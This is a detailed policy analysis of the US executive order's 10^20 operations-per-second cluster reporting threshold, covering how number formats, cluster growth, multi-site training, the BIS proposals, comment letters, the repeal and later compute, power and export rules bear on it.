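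They tested the method by training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit and comparing it with the same model trained in 8-bit. The main measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent worse for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent worse near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model averaged 56.7 on coding, against 59.5 for the 8-bit model, but the engineers think the difference could be noise in the tests.

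Even in this run, the engineers kept about 16 percent of the model's linear layers in 16-bit. Linear layers do most of the model's multiplication, and training failed when the engineers put all of them in 4-bit. They also used more than 4 bits per number for the parts of the model that compare tokens with one another and for the master copy of the parameters.

At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the model threshold. NVIDIA has since trained a much larger model this way. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 4-bit pretraining on 20 trillion tokens for a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token. Counting only the active parameters gives about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of the model threshold. In June 2026, NVIDIA knew of no larger run in its 4-bit format.

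To estimate how much 4-bit training hurt Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's engineers copied the model at three points in the run, switched each copy to 16-bit and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than the copies'. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than training a second model entirely in 16-bit, which would have been expensive, because each copy had already done most of its training in 4-bit.

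The choice of method still matters a great deal. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of 4-bit training on two models, using up to a trillion tokens. With the best method, the models' final losses were up to 1.2 percent and 0.81 percent worse than with 16-bit training. That method still failed after 300 billion tokens when all the layers of the smaller model were in 4-bit. Weaker methods often looked better early on, so a short test can't show whether a method will work for a long run. The researchers conclude that there is still no definitive solution.

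Developers gain much less speed from 4-bit arithmetic than the chip specifications suggest. At peak, Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit numbers. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that 4-bit pretraining of a small model was only about 20 percent faster overall, because only some of the work used 4-bit numbers. The developers switched to 16-bit for roughly the last quarter of the training data.

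Other developers use 4-bit numbers without doing most of the training arithmetic in them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek rounds many of the model's parameters to 4 bits in the later stages of training, then converts them to 8 bits before multiplying. This prepares the model to run with 4-bit parameters, but the cluster's peak 4-bit speed is a poor indicator of how quickly DeepSeek could train it.

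The case for counting 8-bit speed is much stronger. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes low precision as a standard technique for efficient training and credits DeepSeek-V3 with the first successful use of a form of 8-bit training on a 671-billion-parameter model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), however, calls 16-bit the standard practice and shorter formats "a more aggressive step".

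An official who wanted the threshold to reflect how developers actually train would therefore use 8-bit speed in 2026. But the order's wording points to 4-bit. It specified a theoretical maximum, developers have now pretrained large models mostly in 4-bit, and NVIDIA's specifications list "NVFP4 Training". On that reading, an owner would have to report a cluster of 2,900 Rubin chips. If the owner trained in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization, the cluster would need about 250 days to perform 10^26 operations.

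### How quickly the largest clusters grew

Companies also bought many more chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. They measured all speeds at 16-bit precision, which leaves out any gain from shorter formats.

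The leading system at the start of that period was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips that ran at less than 4 percent of the threshold speed. In March 2025, Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit. Company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, faster than the average.

A more recent estimate suggests even faster growth. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Epoch AI's Cottier (2026) estimates that the capacity of the largest data center has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate rests on only ten record-setting data points, and the growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when Cottier varied the data to reflect errors in capacity and opening dates. It therefore doesn't clearly show that growth has accelerated, especially because Cottier measures whole data centers at 8-bit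 precision, while Pilz and colleagues measure clusters at 16-bit precision.

Comparing the largest sites directly gives a growth rate between the two. The largest known US site in mid-2023 had 80 percent of the threshold speed in 8-bit, and the largest in November 2026 had 29 times the threshold. That is 36-fold growth in about three and a half years, or a factor of roughly 2.9 a year.

At that rate, a threshold set just above the largest existing machine soon falls below most new ones. The total stock of chips has also grown. Cottier estimates that worldwide sales through 2025 came to 20.2 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 400 clusters at the threshold, measured in 8-bit operations.

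The size of the largest data center may grow unevenly. Cottier expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If Pilz and colleagues' trend continues, however, the leading system in June 2030 would perform 2 × 10^22 op/s at 16-bit precision, 200 times the threshold. It would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues think power is the most likely obstacle to this growth.

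### More work outside pretraining

In 2023, it was reasonable to associate a very large cluster with a very large pretraining run. The connection is weaker now, partly because the hardware is so fast. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations, the model threshold, in about two days. An owner with that much capacity will use most of it for something other than a single run of that size.

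Reinforcement learning is one of those uses. A developer gives a model problems to solve, has a program or another model score the answers, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model has to run many times to produce those answers, so much of the computing is inference, even though its purpose is training.

In the reinforcement learning described in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model produces its answers using 4-bit parameters directly, while the step that adjusts the model multiplies in 8-bit. A single job therefore uses two of a cluster's peak speeds, and neither fully measures the capacity available.

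Training a model also involves many smaller jobs. After pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's engineers used reinforcement learning on tasks that included coding, reasoning and safety. They also trained more than ten specialized models, then used those to teach the main one. An official who knew only the cluster's size and location could not tell whether its owner was pretraining one model or improving a dozen existing ones.

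Serving users also takes up capacity and has influenced chip design. NVIDIA presents the GB300 as a chip for "reasoning" models, which produce long chains of text before answering, and its main performance claims are about how much text a site can produce. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists a separate 4-bit inference speed, with sparsity, of 50,000 trillion op/s. At that speed, 2,000 chips would reach 10^20 op/s. The words "for training AI" should exclude the inference speed, but the chips can also train, so they would still count at their training speed.

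Few developers publish how they divide their computing, so it is unclear how far the balance has shifted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI still spent more in 2024 on computing for research and development than on serving users, but that it probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

### Training in more than one place

The order's location condition was based on the assumption that a large training run would happen in a single data center, which was already doubtful when the order came out. Pilz and colleagues, citing reports from 2023 and 2025, write that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at several campuses. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough computing power available. Meta's network also joins clusters at different sites.

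In the simplest method, each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the corrections they have calculated, average them and update both copies, so that the next step begins with identical models.

Training across two sites requires relatively little communication between them. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, a full set of 16-bit corrections takes up about 6.5 trillion bits. If a step lasts ten seconds and the developer is willing to use one second for the exchange, the sites need a connection of 6.5 trillion bits per second in each direction, or 17 links of 400 Gbit/s. Each H100 in Meta's clusters has its own 400 Gbit/s connection, so the link between the sites needs only as much capacity as 17 chips have.

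A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, which adds little delay if a training step takes ten seconds. The developer still has to lease or build enough fiber, keep both sites working at the same pace and deal with failures at either one. A larger model or shorter steps would need a faster connection.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. A site that produces answers can send them back as text, which is tiny compared with the model. The site needs a new copy of the parameters from time to time, but it doesn't have to exchange corrections at every step.

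The need for power gives companies a reason to split more training runs across several sites. Pilz and colleagues project a need for 9 gigawatts in 2030, far more than any existing industrial facility requires, and they expect companies may respond this way.

They also faced the same problem of definition as the order's drafters. For their dataset, they considered four ways to set the boundary of an AI supercomputer: one building, one campus, a fixed distance, or no limit as long as the chips could train a large model together. They chose the campus, and acknowledge that their data therefore miss training across several systems. They rejected the last option because it requires network details that owners almost never publish, though a regulator could ask owners for them.

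Under the order, splitting a training run across sites could have kept each cluster below the reporting threshold. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^27 operations, ten times the model threshold, in 90 days at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit precision. The run would need about 80,000 Rubin chips, which the developer could divide among four sites with 20,000 each. Each site would have 80 percent of the threshold speed in 16-bit, so none would be reportable on that basis.

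Faster short number formats make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a run across sites. Each of those sites has 3.5 times the threshold speed in 8-bit. To stay below 10^20 on that measure, the developer would have to divide the chips among at least 15 sites, and on the 4-bit measure among at least 29. A fixed threshold that looks too low for a single cluster is therefore useful against split runs, because it also covers the individual sites.

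### Whether updating would have solved the problem

A common criticism of rules based on computing power is that fixed thresholds become outdated. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) applies this criticism to the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations for models, which stays the same while the computing used for frontier models keeps growing. EU law allows officials to change the number but contains no formula for doing so. Ansari also lists splitting training across reporting boundaries as a way around thresholds.

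The 10^20 cluster threshold was only an interim figure, which the order told Commerce to update. The order was in force for less than 15 months, and most of the threshold's erosion came after that. At the rate Pilz and colleagues found, the leading clusters would have grown about threefold while the order was in force.

BIS's September 2024 draft changed the network and location conditions but kept the figure at 10^20. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the leading clusters had become about 2.2 times as fast since the order came out, so keeping the same figure made the rule stricter relative to the industry. The choice was defensible because few known sites had reached the threshold by then.

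If BIS had instead raised the threshold automatically by a factor of 2.5 a year from the day of the order, the threshold would have been about 2.2 × 10^20 op/s by September 2024. No known US site had reached that speed, even at 8-bit precision, so the first companies to build clusters of the kind the order described would not have had to report them.

The results for the end of November 2026 depend heavily on the rate of increase. The last column counts known US sites by their dense 8-bit speed:

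| Yearly increase | Threshold in op/s | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | Sites above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^20 | 50,500 | At least 38 |
| 1.6 times | 4.3 × 10^20 | 215,000 | At least 7 |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 × 10^21 | 854,000 | 2 |
| 3.3 times | 4.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 million | 0 |

At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, only Colossus 2 and Oracle's site in Abilene would remain covered. The largest known sites of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google would all be exempt, although Amazon's New Carlisle site would miss the threshold by about 4 percent, well within the error of Epoch AI's estimates. If the threshold counted 16-bit speed, even Colossus 2 would fall below it.

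A cluster of 96,000 Rubin chips, costing about $10 billion and drawing 240 megawatts, would be exempt because it would fall just below the threshold in 8-bit. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in under two days in 8-bit, or in about a week in 16-bit. It could also complete the 10^27-operation run from the earlier example at one unreported site.

Raising the threshold by a factor of 1.6 each year, the rate at which the chips in leading clusters improved, would be a more moderate choice. The threshold would then stay at roughly the same number of leading chips. It would still cover the seven largest known sites and all six companies that own them. But a developer with several smaller sites could still divide a large training run among them.

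The best rate depends on what the government wants to know. To identify the few companies with the largest machines, it has to raise the threshold about as fast as the speed of those machines increases. If it wants to know who can train a model with 10^26 operations, newer chips are a reason to lower the threshold or leave it alone, because that ability depends on a cluster's absolute speed, not its rank. More owners would then have to report each year, but the order asked for only a few facts about each cluster, which is a small burden for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

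## What the government collected, what commenters said and what followed the repeal

BIS surveyed AI developers once, in January 2024, and in September 2024 it proposed making developers and cluster owners report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order before BIS finished the rule, so the quarterly reports never began. There is no public evidence that any owner reported a cluster for passing 10^20 op/s.

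The main US laws, orders and bills since then do not use that figure. Most use training compute, what a model can do, or how much electricity a site draws instead.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce until January 28, 2024, to start collecting information, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey two days before the deadline. BIS said in the Federal Register that it had surveyed companies it identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. A cloud company that rented out a large cluster but trained no models might not have received the survey, even though the order placed a separate duty on hardware owners. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) describes the survey as a pilot.

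The answers are confidential, but a letter from a software trade association gives some idea of the questions. SIIA (2024) asked BIS to let companies explain their answers more fully. Its requests suggest that the survey covered topics related to models: benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators.

The survey also came too early to find many large clusters. The first known US site to pass 10^20 op/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic, in Richmond, Virginia, did so about five months later. Companies may still have told BIS about larger clusters under development, which the order also covered.

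### The proposed quarterly reports

BIS's September 2024 proposal would have replaced the survey with a regular procedure:

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it planned to train a model or acquire a cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15.
2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them.
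3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS needed something clarified, the company would have seven days, but could ask for more time.
4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this every quarter. After seven confirmations in a row, it could stop until it had new plans.

According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, a company that failed to report could face a legal order to answer, and possibly a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year's imprisonment. The fine would have been trivial for a company with a billion-dollar cluster, so the legal order and the threat of imprisonment mattered more.

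BIS listed four topics its questions had to address: training activities, the ownership and protection of finished models, safety test results, and other risks. Clusters were not on the list. The draft allowed BIS to ask about other topics, but an owner that only rented out chips might have received a questionnaire written mainly for model developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked BIS to add a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters (MIRI, 2024).

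MIRI also suggested asking owners to list the number and types of chips in each cluster, describe the connections between them, report power use and planned expansions, and estimate how much of the cluster's time went to training and how much to inference. It wanted owners to explain how they could shut a cluster down in an emergency. It cited a data center fire in France, where turning off the electricity took three hours because the building had no universal cut-off.

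A list of chips would have been especially useful because BIS had not said which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. If officials had known the number and model of the chips, they could have calculated the speed in every format.

### Objections to the paperwork

BIS estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. It expected at most 15 companies to have to report. With 15, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about 83 a quarter.

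Three trade groups told BIS that this estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the hardware, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand. SIIA made the same complaint, as did CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, but none of the three groups offered its own estimate.

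The Chamber also misread 333 hours as the maximum for each company. It is the lowest average consistent with BIS's numbers, because dividing the same 5,000 hours among fewer respondents gives a higher average. Five companies, for example, would average 1,000 hours each.

Reporting would have cost little compared with the hardware, even if it had taken much longer than BIS estimated. At ten times BIS's estimate of the hours and an assumed $200 an hour, each company would have spent about $670,000 a year on its reports. The smallest H100 cluster that reached the threshold in dense 8-bit arithmetic cost around $1.8 billion. The time required of the few engineers who could answer the questions was probably a greater concern than the money.

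The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions. Reporting every six months would have been a reasonable compromise, since each notice covered a company's plans for the next six months and two a year would have covered them all.

Annual notices with the same look-ahead would have left half of each year uncovered. If a company had filed on January 15, decided in March to train a reportable model and trained it from August to October, BIS would not have heard about it until the following January. MIRI considered reporting less often than every six months insufficient. It also wanted companies to report unplanned training runs promptly, for example within one business week. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS also asked for reports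 between the regular dates.

All three trade groups asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already described. BIS had partly answered this in the Federal Register, where it wrote that companies with no changes since their last report could simply say so. CCIA wanted the regulation itself to make this clear.

The trade groups had a stronger argument about security. BIS planned to receive notices by email, and the reports could have revealed where the country's most valuable AI hardware was and how companies protected it. SIIA warned against emailing an encrypted file and then sending its password in a second email, because an intruder with access to the inbox would have both.

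### What commenters thought BIS should measure

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the most direct criticism of computing thresholds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It argued that some models trained with a lot of computing may be nearly harmless, while a better-designed model trained with less could be far more dangerous. It wanted BIS to set performance thresholds instead and update them as AI improved. This would have matched draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, which recommended judging risk by what a model can do.

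This argument is strong for models but hard to apply to clusters. A cluster has no capabilities to test until someone trains or runs a model on it. Performance tests also come late, since they require at least a partly trained model, while BIS wanted to hear about plans up to six months in advance.

MIRI agreed that computing was an imperfect guide to risk but thought it was the best measure available. It noted that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months and warned that BIS might have to lower its thresholds as a result.

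SIIA and CCIA wanted a common method for measuring computing. Both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for calculating how much computing a developer used to train a model. Those principles apply to the 10^26 threshold, and a cluster owner could not have used them to decide whether to rate the cluster in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made the most detailed proposal for tracking hardware. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, it asked BIS to create a registry of large groups of advanced chips in the United States, including the individual GPUs in each cluster (Chaudhry, 2024). Chipmakers would report large sales, owners would report large resales, and data centers would report the type and number of their chips. BIS could then compare these records to find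 unreported clusters.

Chaudhry also wanted BIS to plan for technical checks built into the chips, such as a way to confirm a chip's approximate location. A registry depends on honest reporting, and buyers can resell chips until the original record is useless. Location verification would give officials a separate check, though only on chips with the necessary features.

Of the letters from the Center for Data Innovation, the Chamber, CCIA, SIIA, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, only Chaudhry's included the 10^20 op/s figure. He copied the order's definition of a cluster, including the single data center and the 100 Gbit/s network, but did not discuss whether the number was right. None of the six groups asked BIS to choose a number format, although that choice could halve or double the size of a reportable cluster.

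One likely reason is that the thresholds covered only a few large companies, which cared more about what they would have to disclose and how often. An owner with hundreds of thousands of chips would have to report under any reading of the thresholds.

Supporters of open AI development had different concerns. The Center for Data Innovation pointed out that it is often unclear who owns or possesses an openly developed model, so its contributors might not know who had to report. This problem rarely arises for clusters, because someone has bought the chips and pays for the electricity. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote that openness makes software safer and less vulnerable. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts openly available models, also submitted comments.

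### The repeal and the unfinished rule

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms. Some papers wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. That order required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order.

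The comment period on BIS's proposed rule ended 101 days before the repeal, and BIS does not appear to have published a final version before or since. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from November 2024.

The repeal left in place the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order that delegated the Act's survey powers to Commerce. BIS could still have used those powers to ask owners about their clusters, but the president no longer directed it to.

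### Later measures that apply to models

In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, a narrower replacement for the vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training as well as the original run. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law has no cluster threshold and omits SB 1047's requirement that cluster operators check their customers.

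Federal officials have moved away from counting operations. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine advanced models before other trusted partners receive them. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials are to identify the covered models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order has no hardware threshold, and it gave officials until August 1 to define a covered model. Participation is voluntary, so the government could miss an important model if its developer declined.

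Senator Mark Warner proposed a mandatory version the following month. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that his Secure AI Act, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The bill would cover any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health. A developer that failed to provide access would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would also create a public registry of frontier models, but not of the clusters used to train them.

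These tests avoid the problem of an outdated computing threshold, but they don't give the government a list of the machines that could train the next covered model. Getting such a list was a major reason for collecting cluster reports.

### Measuring data centers in megawatts

The bills that apply to data centers mostly deal with electricity, water and pollution, so their sponsors measure size in megawatts. Warner's companion bill, S.5054, covers facilities with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they are used for AI. Owners would disclose their electricity and water use, backup power and other details, and federal agencies would publish the information. Lawyers at King & Spalding think neither of Warner's bills is likely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

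Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán want annual reports on the environmental effects of AI data centers above 50 megawatts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), their bill, H.R. 9183, applies that threshold to either a site's peak load or its rated capacity, and counts connected facilities together. If its buildings were connected, a four-building campus like Meta's site at Hillsboro could not avoid reporting by treating each one separately.

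A third bill, H.R. 9340, sets its threshold at 100 megawatts. It would direct state regulators to consider making large data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it 417 to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it. The Trump administration had already used the same threshold in Executive Order 14318, a July 2025 order to speed up permits. That order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

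Officials would not learn from any of these measures how many AI chips a site has or whether a fast network connects them. But Warner's bill would make public the power use of many sites below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI's inventory is especially likely to miss. Outside researchers could then use the power figures to estimate how many chips those sites have, as they already do for larger sites.

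### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026, BIS returned to measuring computing capacity, this time for export control. Since 2009, it had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not legally buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding its restrictions this way.

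Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million points of total processing performance to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that already served such companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.

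About 760 H100s or 86 Rubin chips, slightly more than one rack, reach 12 million by this score, which BIS already used for individual chips. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the limit equals 7.5 × 10^17 op/s, less than 1 percent of the old cluster threshold. A customer using that much capacity at 40 percent utilization would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so BIS was clearly not trying to identify frontier training runs.

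BIS avoided the main flaw in its 2024 draft, which had left owners to choose a number format, by adding up chip scores. The new rule also treats sites that work together differently, adding up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as one system. This does not depend on the speed of any particular cable, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by installing many slower ones.

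The drawback is that operators have to judge whether their sites function as a single system. Large cloud companies routinely move work and copy data between regions, so many might have to count most of their sites together. Morrison Foerster suggests that these companies consider separating the computing they provide to the restricted companies from the rest, and recommends that industry comment on how BIS adds up capacity.

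The rule partly replaces the 2023 order's provisions on foreign customers. It applies to fewer countries but covers any use of the chips, not only the training of very large models, and it requires a license instead of a report. It does not create an inventory of clusters in the United States.

### Proposals to limit computing

Some researchers want to use computing thresholds to restrict AI development, which leads them to very different numbers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits of 10^20 op/s for running an AI system and 10^27 operations for training one.

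Aguirre's figure matches the order's cluster threshold, but the order only required owners to report such machines, while Aguirre would prohibit running any system faster than that. His limit is high for a single ordinary model. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model, has 55 billion active parameters, so a machine running at 10^20 op/s could in theory produce about 900 million tokens a second with it. The limit would mainly affect much larger models, or enormous numbers of copies working together as one system.

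Scher and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIRI, go much further in a draft treaty intended to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which is about 1.6 × 10^16 op/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1/6,300 of the cluster threshold.

A figure this low makes sense only because the treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of the order's model threshold. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would take about five years to reach that limit. A developer trying to evade the ban would have to spread a run over a very large number of unregistered clusters. The drawback of the low figure is that inspectors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and small companies as well as frontier developers.

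The table shows how many H100s would meet each test. The counts for the power-based tests use an assumed site power of 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the figure for xAI's expanded Colossus.

| Test | Size | H100s | Share of 10^20 op/s, dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02 percent |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | 12 million points | 760 | 0.75 percent |
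| Warner's S.5054 | 25 MW | 16,700 | 16 percent |
| Beyer and Barragán's H.R. 9183 | 50 MW | 33,300 | 33 percent |
| H.R. 9340 | 100 MW | 66,700 | 66 percent |
| Aguirre's limit on running a system | 10^20 op/s | 101,100 | 100 percent |

### Fixed, relative and power-based tests

An owner can easily check a cluster against a fixed threshold in operations per second, provided the government says which number format to use or applies a score like the one in the export rules. But someone has to keep changing the threshold, and the reasons for changing it can conflict.

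Growth in the largest clusters is a reason to raise the threshold, but MIRI's concern about more efficient training is a reason to lower it. If Commerce had halved the threshold every eight months from the day of the order, a formula MIRI did not propose, it would have reached about 4 × 10^18 op/s by the end of November 2026, equivalent to about 4,100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is less than 1/400 of what the threshold would be if Commerce had raised it 2.5-fold each year. An agency told to update a threshold therefore has little guidance unless it also knows which clusters the threshold is meant to identify.

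A test defined relative to the state of the art avoids the need for updates. President Biden used one in Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025, to make federal land available for AI data centers. The order defined a frontier AI data center as one that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched or exceeded the state of the art in either performance or the computing used to develop it. Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

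The definition would have worked badly as a reporting rule, because developers keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 run from 6.4 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^26 operations. A company would need 21,000 H100s by the lowest estimate, or 182,000 by the highest, to match that model in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Only OpenAI knew which estimate was closer, and the order did not specify whether 90 days was a reasonable time. These problems mattered less for choosing who could lease federal land, since officials could examine each applicant's plans.

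Relative tests have also come up in the debate over selling chips to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would change with current technology, along with a limit on China's total computing power. A rolling threshold is more practical than asking each owner to compare itself with its rivals, because officials could calculate and publish it. BIS could do the same for clusters, announcing a new number each year based on the reports it had received.

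Power is the easiest of the three to verify. Utilities and permit records show how much electricity a site can draw, analysts can estimate it from cooling equipment, and the owner cannot change it by choosing another number format. A fixed number of megawatts also allows for some progress in hardware, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity:

| Site power | Speed with H100s, dense 8-bit | Speed with Rubin chips, dense 8-bit |
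|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 3.3 × 10^19 op/s | 1.8 × 10^20 op/s |
| 50 MW | 6.6 × 10^19 op/s | 3.5 × 10^20 op/s |
| 100 MW | 1.3 × 10^20 op/s | 7.0 × 10^20 op/s |

A 50-megawatt threshold would have suited the hardware of 2023 well. Using 16-bit arithmetic, a site of that size with H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 88 days, which is close to the normal length of a large training run. The order's cluster threshold would not have covered such a site, whether counted in dense 16-bit or dense 8-bit operations.

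With Rubin chips, the same site would need only about 36 days in 16-bit arithmetic. A Rubin cluster that just reaches 10^20 op/s in 8-bit arithmetic would draw about 14 megawatts, which is below every power threshold in these bills. A power test also covers large data centers that do no AI work, unless the law excludes them, as Beyer and Barragán's bill does.

The choice of test matters less if the government collects the right information from owners who have to report. A 25-megawatt trigger, limited to sites with AI chips, would have caught clusters well below 10^20 op/s in 2023. If owners then had to list their chips and network connections, as MIRI recommended, officials could calculate speed in any format and decide which sites worked as one machine. Catching clusters of the newest chips would still require a lower power limit or a second test based on the number of chips.
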